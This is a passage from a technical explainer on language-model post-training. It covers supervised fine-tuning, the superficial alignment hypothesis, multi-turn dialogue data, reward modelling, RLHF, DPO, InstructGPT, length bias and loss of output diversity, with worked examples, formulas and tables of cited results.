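The three rules require no training. They gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalise words already in the response, and change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The first rule mattered most, since removing it lowered the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%. Much of what separates a base model from an assistant is thus the ability to end a response. But even with all three rules, the model lost about three in four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues call only one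 of the three responses they print a really good answer.

### Where more examples keep helping

The experiments of Lin, Hewitt and their colleagues used general chat prompts and a judge that responds partly to manner. Tests with checkable answers are harder on the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from several families on increasing numbers of examples. On tasks such as mathematics and questions that take several steps of reasoning, style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Accuracy kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

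P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, the factor would be about 1.07, and a score of 40 would rise to about 43. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held well past the point where formatting had stopped improving. The paper's error analysis links the later gains to better reasoning.

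Does this refute the hypothesis? That depends on what "superficial" means, and the original version didn't define it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

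On this definition, the hypothesis is that having a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured the length of each. A program might contain a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. The length of any working program is an upper limit on C.

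On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models started at between 2.6% and 29.6% accuracy. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. It reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The last six points therefore required more than 250 times as much information as the earlier gain. This reconciles the earlier findings, because a model can gain most of its accuracy from very little data and still improve slowly as the data grows.

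Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their results support the hypothesis. But they don't specify how short the program must be or how high the score must be, so their version is hard to refute. A short program also needn't be superficial in the ordinary sense, because a few hundred bytes are enough for a prompt that conveys a method of working as well as a tone.

Their comparison with finished models suggests that post-training may play a larger role. The best GSM8K score they could get from the SmolLM3 base model was 58.4%, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey specific instructions, the scores were 49.6% and 70.5%. SmolLM3's post-training data included the training examples for both tests, which may explain part of the gap. Stages after SFT may also explain some of it.

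Instruction tuning can raise a model's test score without improving the tested ability. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well OLMo 2 base models and their instruction-tuned versions keep track of things in a story. The tuned models gained up to 52.4 percentage points when answering an explicit question. They didn't improve on an implicit measure of the same skill, and the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuned models had become better at putting what they tracked into an answer. Here too, "instruction-tuned" may include preference training.

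Together, the tests support the hypothesis for manner and for recognising requests, but count against it for multi-step reasoning. The RLHF Book similarly says that small, focused datasets can give strong results for chat, but excludes harder skills such as mathematics and code from this claim.

### The limits of imitation

A stronger model can supply example responses cheaply. According to Lin and colleagues, 2023 work by Gudibande and others showed that imitating a model such as ChatGPT doesn't always give good results, and that factual content depends on a strong base model. This is unsurprising given how SFT works. Every response from the stronger model has its tone and layout, so the model being trained learns both from every example. A given fact may appear only once, and learning it does little for questions about other facts. The trained model can therefore sound like the stronger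 one long before it is as accurate. The gap can narrow, though, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on reasoning tasks kept rising with more examples.

The loss also gives a reason to expect confident errors. Suppose the target answer to a question about a minor cup final names the winner, but the base model never learned who won. Training still raises the probability of that name. The model may memorise it, but the tendency to name a winner carries over to other questions. "I don't know" would be a better target for this model, but not for one that had already learned the answer, so developers need to test what their model has learned before they can choose the right target.

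Tuning can also make a model do worse on facts it had already learned. Lin and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the official SFT version answered that the name hadn't changed. This is only one example, but they cite larger drops from other work. Llama 13B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.5 to 30.3 after SFT on one dataset. Its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after SFT on another.

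Lin and colleagues interpret these drops as forgetting. But a short period of tuning probably didn't erase nearly all of a model's reasoning, and part of the drop may come from a change in how the model answers. Such effects can be large. T0's median score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts without changing the model.

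SFT also has no way of telling the model that an answer is bad. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, show this by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. SFT gives the same average update as reinforcement learning in which a response y to a prompt x earns this reward:

r(x, y) = 1 / π(y | x) if y is exactly the example response, and 0 otherwise

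Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y. If the example response to the football question is "Which final?", then "Which final do you mean?" gets a reward of 0, as does a confident wrong answer. The formula also gives the largest rewards to the least likely examples. "Which final?" had a probability of 0.01 in the worked example of the loss, so its reward would be 100.

Jiang and colleagues describe a proposed correction that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, so that unlikely tokens no longer dominate. This reduces the imbalance but still doesn't use bad answers. In an experiment they also describe, penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so bad answers evidently contain useful information that SFT leaves out.

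The last limit is that the model continues from different text in training than in use. During SFT, it predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a good answer. In use, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compare this to behaviour cloning, in which a machine copies an expert's actions. A small error takes the machine into a situation the expert never faced, where further errors are more likely. If a model had an independent 1% chance at each token of departing from the kind of text in its examples, only 13% of its 200-token answers would contain no departure. Many departures are harmless, but the examples seldom show how to recover from the others.

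Using examples from outside the model also gives SFT an advantage. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that such examples can show a model behaviour it would not yet produce reliably by itself. If a model never asks "Which final?", a developer can write the question into the training data.

### What the evidence credits to this stage

- Recognising a request as a request. The evidence for this is the strongest, and the change takes very little training. Even a model that has trained only on poems will usually answer a question instead of adding more questions.
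- Answer format, including layout, length and where to stop. Raghavendra and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough for the style and format of a particular task.
- Coverage of task types. When Wei and colleagues added clusters of training tasks one at a time, up to seven, the average on held-out tasks rose with every cluster except sentiment analysis and showed no sign of levelling off. Much of the underlying ability comes from pretraining, but on reasoning tasks more examples also improve accuracy.
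- A default persona. SFT can make a polite, careful assistant the model's normal way of responding, so that it no longer needs a prompt like URIAL. The credit is only partial, because later stages change the persona too, as DPO did in Nguyen's coin-flip test.

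## What training on whole conversations adds

Dialogue training uses the same masked loss as instruction tuning, but the right reply at each turn depends on everything the user and the assistant have written so far.

Datasets of single prompts contain no examples of some skills that conversation requires. After the assistant names the winner of the World Cup final, the user might ask "Who scored for them?", and the model has to work out who "them" refers to. If the user adds "One line per answer, please", the model should follow that request in every later reply. It has to accept a correction when the user says "No, I meant the women's final". When the user changes the topic with "What should I cook tonight?", the model should drop the football but still answer in one line. According to *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025), models often fail to link a message to earlier rounds or to fill in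 what the user has left unsaid.

Models respond differently to a conversation pasted into one prompt than to the same conversation divided into turns. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models the same histories in both formats and tested them on calling outside programs over several turns. The models scored about 6–8% higher when the chat template marked each turn than when one user message held the entire history.

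### Thirty conversations in LIMA

The clearest early evidence for dialogue training comes from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 single-turn examples, without preference training. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They also added an end-of-turn token, because the model might have learned another meaning for the existing end-of-text token during pretraining.

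The researchers then held ten live conversations with the model and graded each reply. The replies were surprisingly coherent and referred back to earlier turns, although the fine-tuning data contained no conversations. But in six of the ten, the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges.

Next they collected 30 multi-turn conversations, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They trained a new version from the base model on all 1,030 examples and started ten more conversations with the same prompts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and failure rates they report.

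| Grade | 1,000 single-turn examples | The same plus 30 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 19 of 42 replies (45.2%) | 35 of 46 replies (76.1%) |
| Pass | 8 (19.0%) | 10 (21.7%) |
| Fail | 15 (35.7%) | 1 (2.2%) |

When they compared whole conversations, they judged the new version significantly better in seven and tied in three. In one pair, the user asks for a story about a time machine and later for a summary. The first version's summary is the story's opening sentence, slightly extended, while the new version lists the main points. The new version also accepts the user's complaint that its title doesn't fit the story, but then defends the title.

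The researchers graded their own models and used only ten conversations, though a fall from 15 failures to one is hard to attribute to chance. They also didn't test a version trained on 30 extra single-turn examples. Those examples would probably have made little difference, since a smaller model didn't improve when trained on up to 16 times as many single-turn examples from one source. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little supervision to show that ability.

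*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) compares models on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn conversations. Models tuned on the Alpaca dataset consistently beat models tuned on LIMA's, and the paper suggests that the quantity of data matters more than its quality in dialogue. But Alpaca's 52,000 examples are all single-turn, so training on conversations can't explain the advantage.

### Experiments on newer models

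Researchers have since varied the multi-turn data in newer models, with less dramatic results. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) worked with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose SFT data is mostly single-turn. They took requests that make sense alone and put up to seven related exchanges before each. A judge model compared the tested model's reply in that conversation with GPT-4's reply to the same request asked alone. A second comparison replaced GPT-4's reply with the tested model's own reply to the request asked alone, so a model would win half the time if the earlier turns neither helped nor hurt it.

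They continued training the SFT checkpoint on 10,000 synthetic conversations. As a control, they cut the same conversations down to one or two user turns.

| Olmo 3 7B | Win rate against GPT-4, request alone | Win rate against GPT-4, after earlier turns | Win rate against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 23.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| + conversations cut to one turn | 25.5% | 16.9% | 40.2% |
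| + conversations cut to two turns | 22.7% | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| + full conversations, up to eight turns | 25.6% | 20.7% | 41.9% |

The original checkpoint's win rate against GPT-4 fell by more than half when earlier turns were included, and training on the full conversations recovered most of the loss. Training on the one-turn version produced 6.9 of the 10.7 points gained on that measure and nearly all of the gain in the last column, so most of the benefit came from extra chat data of any kind. Training on more than one turn seems to have added about four points, and two turns were enough for that. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

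The extra SFT also lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether it follows specific instructions, from 81.3 to 72.8, and its MMLU score from 66.7 to 63.2. The one-turn version lost about as much on IFEval and more on MMLU, so the number of turns didn't cause the drops. Graf and colleagues suspect the cause was the quality of the models that generated the replies. When they added conversations to the DPO data instead, both scores stayed about the same, and the win rate against the model's own single-turn replies still rose, from 35.0% to as much as 44.2%.

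The last request in the test always stands alone, so the model never has to work out what "them" refers to or remember a constraint. The test measures whether earlier turns worsen a reply that doesn't depend on them. This problem affects more than small open models. GPT-5.2's multi-turn replies won 47.6% of comparisons with its own single-turn replies, and GPT-5 Chat's won 40.2%.

On harder tasks, multi-turn data has sometimes done harm. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 700 single-turn or 700 multi-turn examples of calling tools. Its multi-turn score was 22.7 before training, 20.2 after the single-turn examples and only 15.9 after the multi-turn ones. They suggest that errors accumulate over the steps of an example, so that a reply marked correct may build on a poor decision several turns back. They trained each version only once, but the drop is large. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey,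 describes a method called ReSURE that addresses such unreliable targets during multi-turn fine-tuning.<br>

Results on reasoning are similar. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares two versions of a small Qwen model, one trained on single attempts and one trained on repeated attempts with feedback in between. The two did about equally well when given eight turns, but the version trained on repeated attempts did worse when given only one. The version trained on single attempts was also about as accurate with eight turns as with eight independent attempts, so it gained little from seeing its earlier wrong answers.

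Mathematics or tool use may have limited the scores in both of these experiments more than conversation did. Keeping track of instructions is closer to a conversational skill, and one model still had much room to improve at it after training on many multi-turn examples. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model whose SFT data had 9 million examples and 66.7 million turns. After SFT and two rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, the model scored 31.1 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of hard tasks in long conversations. A further round of reinforcement learning, aimed partly at retaining instructions across turns, raised the score to 55.8. The score of 31.1 doesn't measure the effect of SFT alone, because the first two rounds of reinforcement learning may have weakened what the model learned from SFT.

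### Where the conversations come from

The difficulties an assistant practises on depend on who writes the user's turns. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write both sides of each conversation, with suggestions from a model. It then converted the data for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, into dialogues and mixed the two sets. A trainer who writes both sides already knows what the "user" means, so a misunderstanding appears only if the trainer thinks to invent one. OpenAI acknowledged that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The conversations may have contributed to this, but so may RLHF, which the model also went through.

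For *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google collected 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns between crowdworkers and the model itself. Five other crowdworkers rated each reply on whether it was sensible, specific and interesting. In another 8,000 conversations, some workers raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke harmful replies, and others rated the replies for safety. The team trained the model to predict these ratings, used the predictions to select 800,000 turns from 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue, and fine-tuned it on those turns.

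People aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, and the safety rules reflected American society. Rating one reply at a time may also have missed faults that only show over a conversation. For example, LaMDA sometimes tried to end the conversation too soon, or repeatedly promised to answer a question later, though a single such promise can look sensible.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. Each conversation is a tree, in which one message can have several alternative replies, and volunteers added to it one message at a time. Of those who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A few heavy contributors wrote a large share of the messages. The method also affects repair, because the volunteer who writes the user's second message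 often didn't write the first message and can only guess whether the assistant misunderstood the first message.

Generating both sides with models is much cheaper. To build UltraChat, Ding, Chen and colleagues (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, 2023) had one copy of ChatGPT play the user and another play the assistant. They produced about 1.5 million conversations, averaging 3.8 turns, without any human queries. When the simulated user was given only the conversation so far, it tended to slip into the assistant's role, so they added prompts that gave it various personalities. They also removed "Thank you" and "You're welcome" to make the users more realistic. This made the conversations less polite and removed some of the short responses people use to show that an answer satisfied them.

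Simulated users still drift into the assistant's role. Liu and colleagues had to remind Claude 4 to respond as a user and not as an assistant. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that GPT models stayed in the user's role better when the researchers swapped the template's labels, so that the simulated user wrote in the assistant's place. Simulated users are also patient and thorough, which makes the assistant's work easier. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a model trained to play users produced more varied conversations than GPT-4o did in the same role, and the assistants performed worse with it.

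Graf and colleagues generated related questions or paraphrases independently, rather than simulating a live exchange, and stacked them into a conversation with the original request last. This prevents drift, but the user turns are written without access to the assistant's replies, so they can't correct misunderstandings in them. Training on these stacked conversations gave better test results than training on a mixture that also included conversations in which a model generated both sides. However, the test conversations also consisted of related, self-contained questions, which may have favoured the stacked data.

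Logs of real use contain messages from people who actually wanted something. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected just over a million. About 41% had more than one turn, and 3.7% had more than ten. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that the conversations include ambiguous requests and switches between languages, which carefully generated data often lacks.

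The logs are biased too. In a sample of the English conversations, 61.9% began with a request for help with writing or creative work. Automatic classifiers marked more than 10% of user turns as toxic. GPT-3.5 wrote the assistant's replies in about three-quarters of the conversations, so a model trained on them learns GPT-3.5's habits, including its misunderstandings. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic in a later, larger release and used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

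Training on real conversations doesn't guarantee good follow-up replies. Zhao, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on WildChat and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded the replies out of ten. The model scored 6.80 on first turns and 5.90 on second turns. Llama 2's official chat version, which was trained with RLHF, scored lower on first turns, at 6.41, but fell only to 6.12 on second turns. The two models differ in much besides RLHF, so we can't tell from this comparison why the official version's score fell less.

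### When the model's own mistakes enter the history

In SFT, the model predicts each reply from a history that usually contains good assistant turns, written by people or by a stronger model. In use, the history contains the model's own replies, some of them wrong. The same mismatch occurs from token to token within a single answer, but in a conversation an error can also carry over from one reply to the next.

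Suppose twelve friends are ordering pizza, and each pizza feeds three. A user asks a deployed model how many pizzas they need, then what the order costs at £11 a pizza, then how much each person owes. The model gets the first answer wrong.

| Quantity | Training conversation | Conversation in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pizzas needed | 4 | 3 |
| Total cost | £44 | £33 |
| Cost per person | £3.67 | £2.75 |

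The last two answers in use are correct calculations from a wrong number. Dialogue training can encourage this behaviour if the assistant's earlier answers in the training data are nearly always right. A model that builds on those answers then predicts the next reply well, so training does little to teach it to check them. A better reply to the second question would say that the group needs four pizzas, not three, so the total is £44. Computing the loss on only the last reply can teach the model this correction without teaching it the mistake.

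Such histories become more common as conversations get longer. Liu and colleagues found signs of compounding when they ran the same models with ten random seeds. Single-turn scores barely changed, but multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3%, because small early differences could change the rest of a conversation.

Weak earlier replies don't always make later ones worse. Graf and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant turns in their test with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The original SFT checkpoint's win rate against GPT-4 fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and that of a version trained on 20,000 conversations rose from 22.2% to 23.3%. But the final requests in their test don't depend on the earlier answers, so a mistake like the wrong number in the pizza example wouldn't have affected the final reply.

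One remedy is to collect target replies for conversations that include the model's own output. Thoppilan and colleagues did this for factual claims by having crowdworkers talk with LaMDA, look up claims that needed checking, and rewrite its replies to match what they found. The model then learned to revise its own drafts. In one transcript, LaMDA drafts a reply claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró. Its searches turn up no evidence for this, so it replaces the claim with a mention of her background in Japanese flower arrangement.

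Another remedy is to train directly on the model's own output. Kumar and colleagues describe MIXER, an early method that starts with the ordinary likelihood loss and gradually gives more weight to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's comparisons for ChatGPT also started from the model's own conversations. Trainers chatted with the model, OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random and sampled alternatives, and the trainers ranked them. The trainers were therefore ranking replies in conversations that contained the model's own mistakes. Unlike a crowdworker's rewrite, a ranking can't supply a good reply when all the alternatives are bad.

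## What preference training changes, and why it needs a starting point

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison between two responses identifies a worse response as well as a better one. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka imagines two correct explanations of a technical method, one in the two sentences the user asked for and one a page long. SFT on the short explanation raises its probability without indicating which of its features matter. A rater's choice of the short explanation over the long one adds the information that the long one was worse. Raters can often choose the better of two answers even when they would struggle to write an ideal one themselves.

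A single preference pair doesn't show why the rater chose one answer over the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater may have wanted the correct name, the longer answer or the caution, and the label would be the same in each case. Raschka therefore recommends pairs that differ only in the quality the developer wants to teach.

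### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, the responses that raters compare come mostly from the SFT model. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The standard link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

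If y_w is the response to prompt x that won a comparison and y_l is the one that lost, the reward model's loss on that pair is −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the rewards for winning and losing responses.

Suppose the reward model scores a direct answer to the football question at 1.0 and "Which final?" at 0.5. The gap of 0.5 means raters choose the direct answer about 62% of the time. Scores of 11.0 and 10.5 would fit these choices equally well, since only the gap matters.

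The 62% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the answer, or that 62% of raters always want an answer while the rest always want the model to ask. One score per response can't distinguish these cases. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that give each rater a separate reliability or each group a separate reward, but developers who use them still have to decide whose preferences the finished model should follow.

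### Reward minus a penalty

Reinforcement learning against the reward model then tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate, and β sets how much the separation costs. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the language model could drift towards text that scores well but that raters would dislike. Early RLHF systems mostly did this training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also limits the size of each update.

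The best possible π for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose an SFT model asks "Which final?" 10% of the time and answers directly 90% of the time, the rewards are those above, and β = 0.5.

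| | Asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after SFT | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| exp(reward/β) | 2.718 | 7.389 |
| Old probability × exp(reward/β) | 0.272 | 6.650 |
| Probability after preference training | 0.039 | 0.961 |

The probability of the question falls from 10% to 3.9%, where the objective reaches its maximum of 0.967. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.950, which is the average reward with no penalty. Eliminating the question would raise the reward to 1.000 but add a penalty of 0.053, for a total of 0.947.

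Raters preferred the question 38% of the time, but the trained model asks it only 4% of the time, so it doesn't reproduce their division of opinion. With β = 0.1, it would ask about 0.07% of the time. If raters had instead preferred the question by the same margin, the rate at which the model asks it would have risen from 10% to 23% at the original β.

### Why the starting point matters

Preference training redistributes probability among responses the reference model can already produce. If the SFT model's probability of asking were zero, it would stay at zero, because zero times any reward factor is zero. Demonstrations can therefore add responses that preference training cannot.

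Real language models give every string of tokens some probability, so in practice the problem is a very low starting probability, not zero. Suppose the SFT model responds with a clarifying question once in a million times. For that to reach 50% in the illustration, the reward gap would have to be 6.9 in the question's favour, which means raters would choose it 999 times in 1,000. The model would also have to generate the question during training before it could be rewarded. If it wrote one response to each of 30,000 prompts, the chance of getting at least one clarifying question would be about 3%. A few dozen demonstrations could solve this, because SFT raises the probability of a target response however rarely the model generates it.

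Zhao and colleagues call these two kinds of change support expansion, which makes a useful behaviour reachable, and policy reshaping, which improves choices among behaviours that are already reachable. They use each label to describe a method's main effect. SFT can also reshape the policy, and reinforcement learning with strong guidance can sometimes make a rare behaviour reachable.

Raschka gives more practical reasons for starting from an SFT model. It already follows the chat template, so it doesn't have to learn the template from comparisons. Its responses are also plausible enough for comparisons between them to be informative, whereas choosing between a good answer and gibberish is easy but provides little information. SFT isn't mathematically required, though, and some developers start reinforcement learning from a base model that already produces enough acceptable responses.

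### DPO: the same aim without the loop

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

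L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Before training, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.693. Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the strongest effect from pairs where the model's implied reward is higher for the loser.

The example shows that the aim is the same. When the probability of the question has fallen to 3.9%, the bracket is ln(0.961/0.90) − ln(0.039/0.10), or about 1. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, the original reward gap. If the direct answer wins 62% of the pairs, the average DPO loss is lowest at this point.

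In a real dataset, the answer might win every pair. The loss would then keep falling as the question's probability approached zero, and β would set no floor on that probability. A reward model fitted to those pairs would also keep widening the gap between its scores for the two responses. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two ratios, both responses can become less likely. Suppose the model can write other responses, and the answer falls from 90% to 60% while the question falls from 10% to 1%. The loss on a pair that the answer won drops to 0.33, although 39% of the probability has gone to responses that no rater compared.

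DPO's preference pairs can come from anywhere, including responses the model didn't write. If a person writes "Which final?" and a rater prefers it to a guess, DPO can raise that reply's probability even in a model that rarely produces clarifying questions, but it still relies on a demonstration, which is the person's reply.

DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but Liu, Shi and Sun think a separate reward model can still be useful when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions behind DPO's formula are doubtful.

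### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made the three-step recipe standard. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for its models, which were built on GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine model responses |
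| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from at least 200,000 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted a contractor's choices 72% of the time if they had trained on that contractor's rankings, and 70% of the time if they had not.

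Contractors then judged the finished models on prompts from new customers. From worst to best, they ranked GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model and the PPO models. At 175 billion parameters, the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, to prompted GPT-3 in 71% and to the SFT model in 73.4%. The last two figures are too close to rank prompted GPT-3 against the SFT model, and their order comes from comparing each model with a common baseline. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

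Contractors who had produced no training data gave similar verdicts, so the gain over SFT doesn't come only from pleasing the people who did the ranking. But InstructGPT's training also used far more human judgements than the SFT model's. The result shows that adding comparisons helped, but not how well OpenAI would have done by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

Preference training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage.

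Some details of the training recipe gave the model little chance to earn a reward by asking clarifying questions. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to do their best to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Each round of reinforcement learning had one prompt and one response, so the reward model scored a question before any user could reply to it. These details alone don't show whether the model asked less often as a result.

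### How much of the gain is length

RLHF usually makes responses longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from the added length. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers, Stack has technical questions with upvotes as preferences, and RLCD has multi-turn conversations with preferences generated by a model.

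Researchers sorted responses by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the rewards of SFT and PPO responses within each band, so any gain that remained couldn't be due to longer responses. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a target, such as 156 tokens. Simulated annotators compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length reward |
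|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain, and the length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the WebGPT SFT model and kept the longest, the selected responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Responses from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty lowered the length-reward model's win rate from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive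 text.

They trace the bias mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and it predicted human choices only 61.5% of the time. After they balanced the training pairs by length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. A reward model like that would put a two-word reply such as "Which final?" at a disadvantage, however useful the question was.

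### Generalisation and variety

The formula for the optimum also suggests a loss of variety, since multiplying by exp(reward/β) concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested for this loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, and measured how well each stage's gains carry over to unfamiliar inputs. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 responses and the reward model selects one.

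Kirk and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. RLHF beat SFT on both, but every method did worse on news by about the same amount, so RLHF had no advantage in generalising. On instruction following, RLHF's lead grew clearly only on the hardest test, where each prompt contained several steps that built on one another. Kirk and colleagues call the results mixed once they account for performance on familiar inputs, and suggest that RLHF may help most when users' requests are very different from the training data.

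To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries, though no less varied on a measure of logical contradiction. Across different posts, the gap was small, and best-of-16 was at least as varied as SFT in wording and meaning. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, so the way RLHF optimises the reward must be part of the cause of the gap.

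In the experiment, raising β lowered both performance and variety, although it should have kept the model closer to the SFT model and restored some variety. Training apparently doesn't settle at the formula's optimum, so the 4% in the illustration indicates the direction of the change more than its size. On instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety, but their measures were less suited to the longer outputs in that task.

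In newer models, SFT can cause a larger loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three lines of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
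| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

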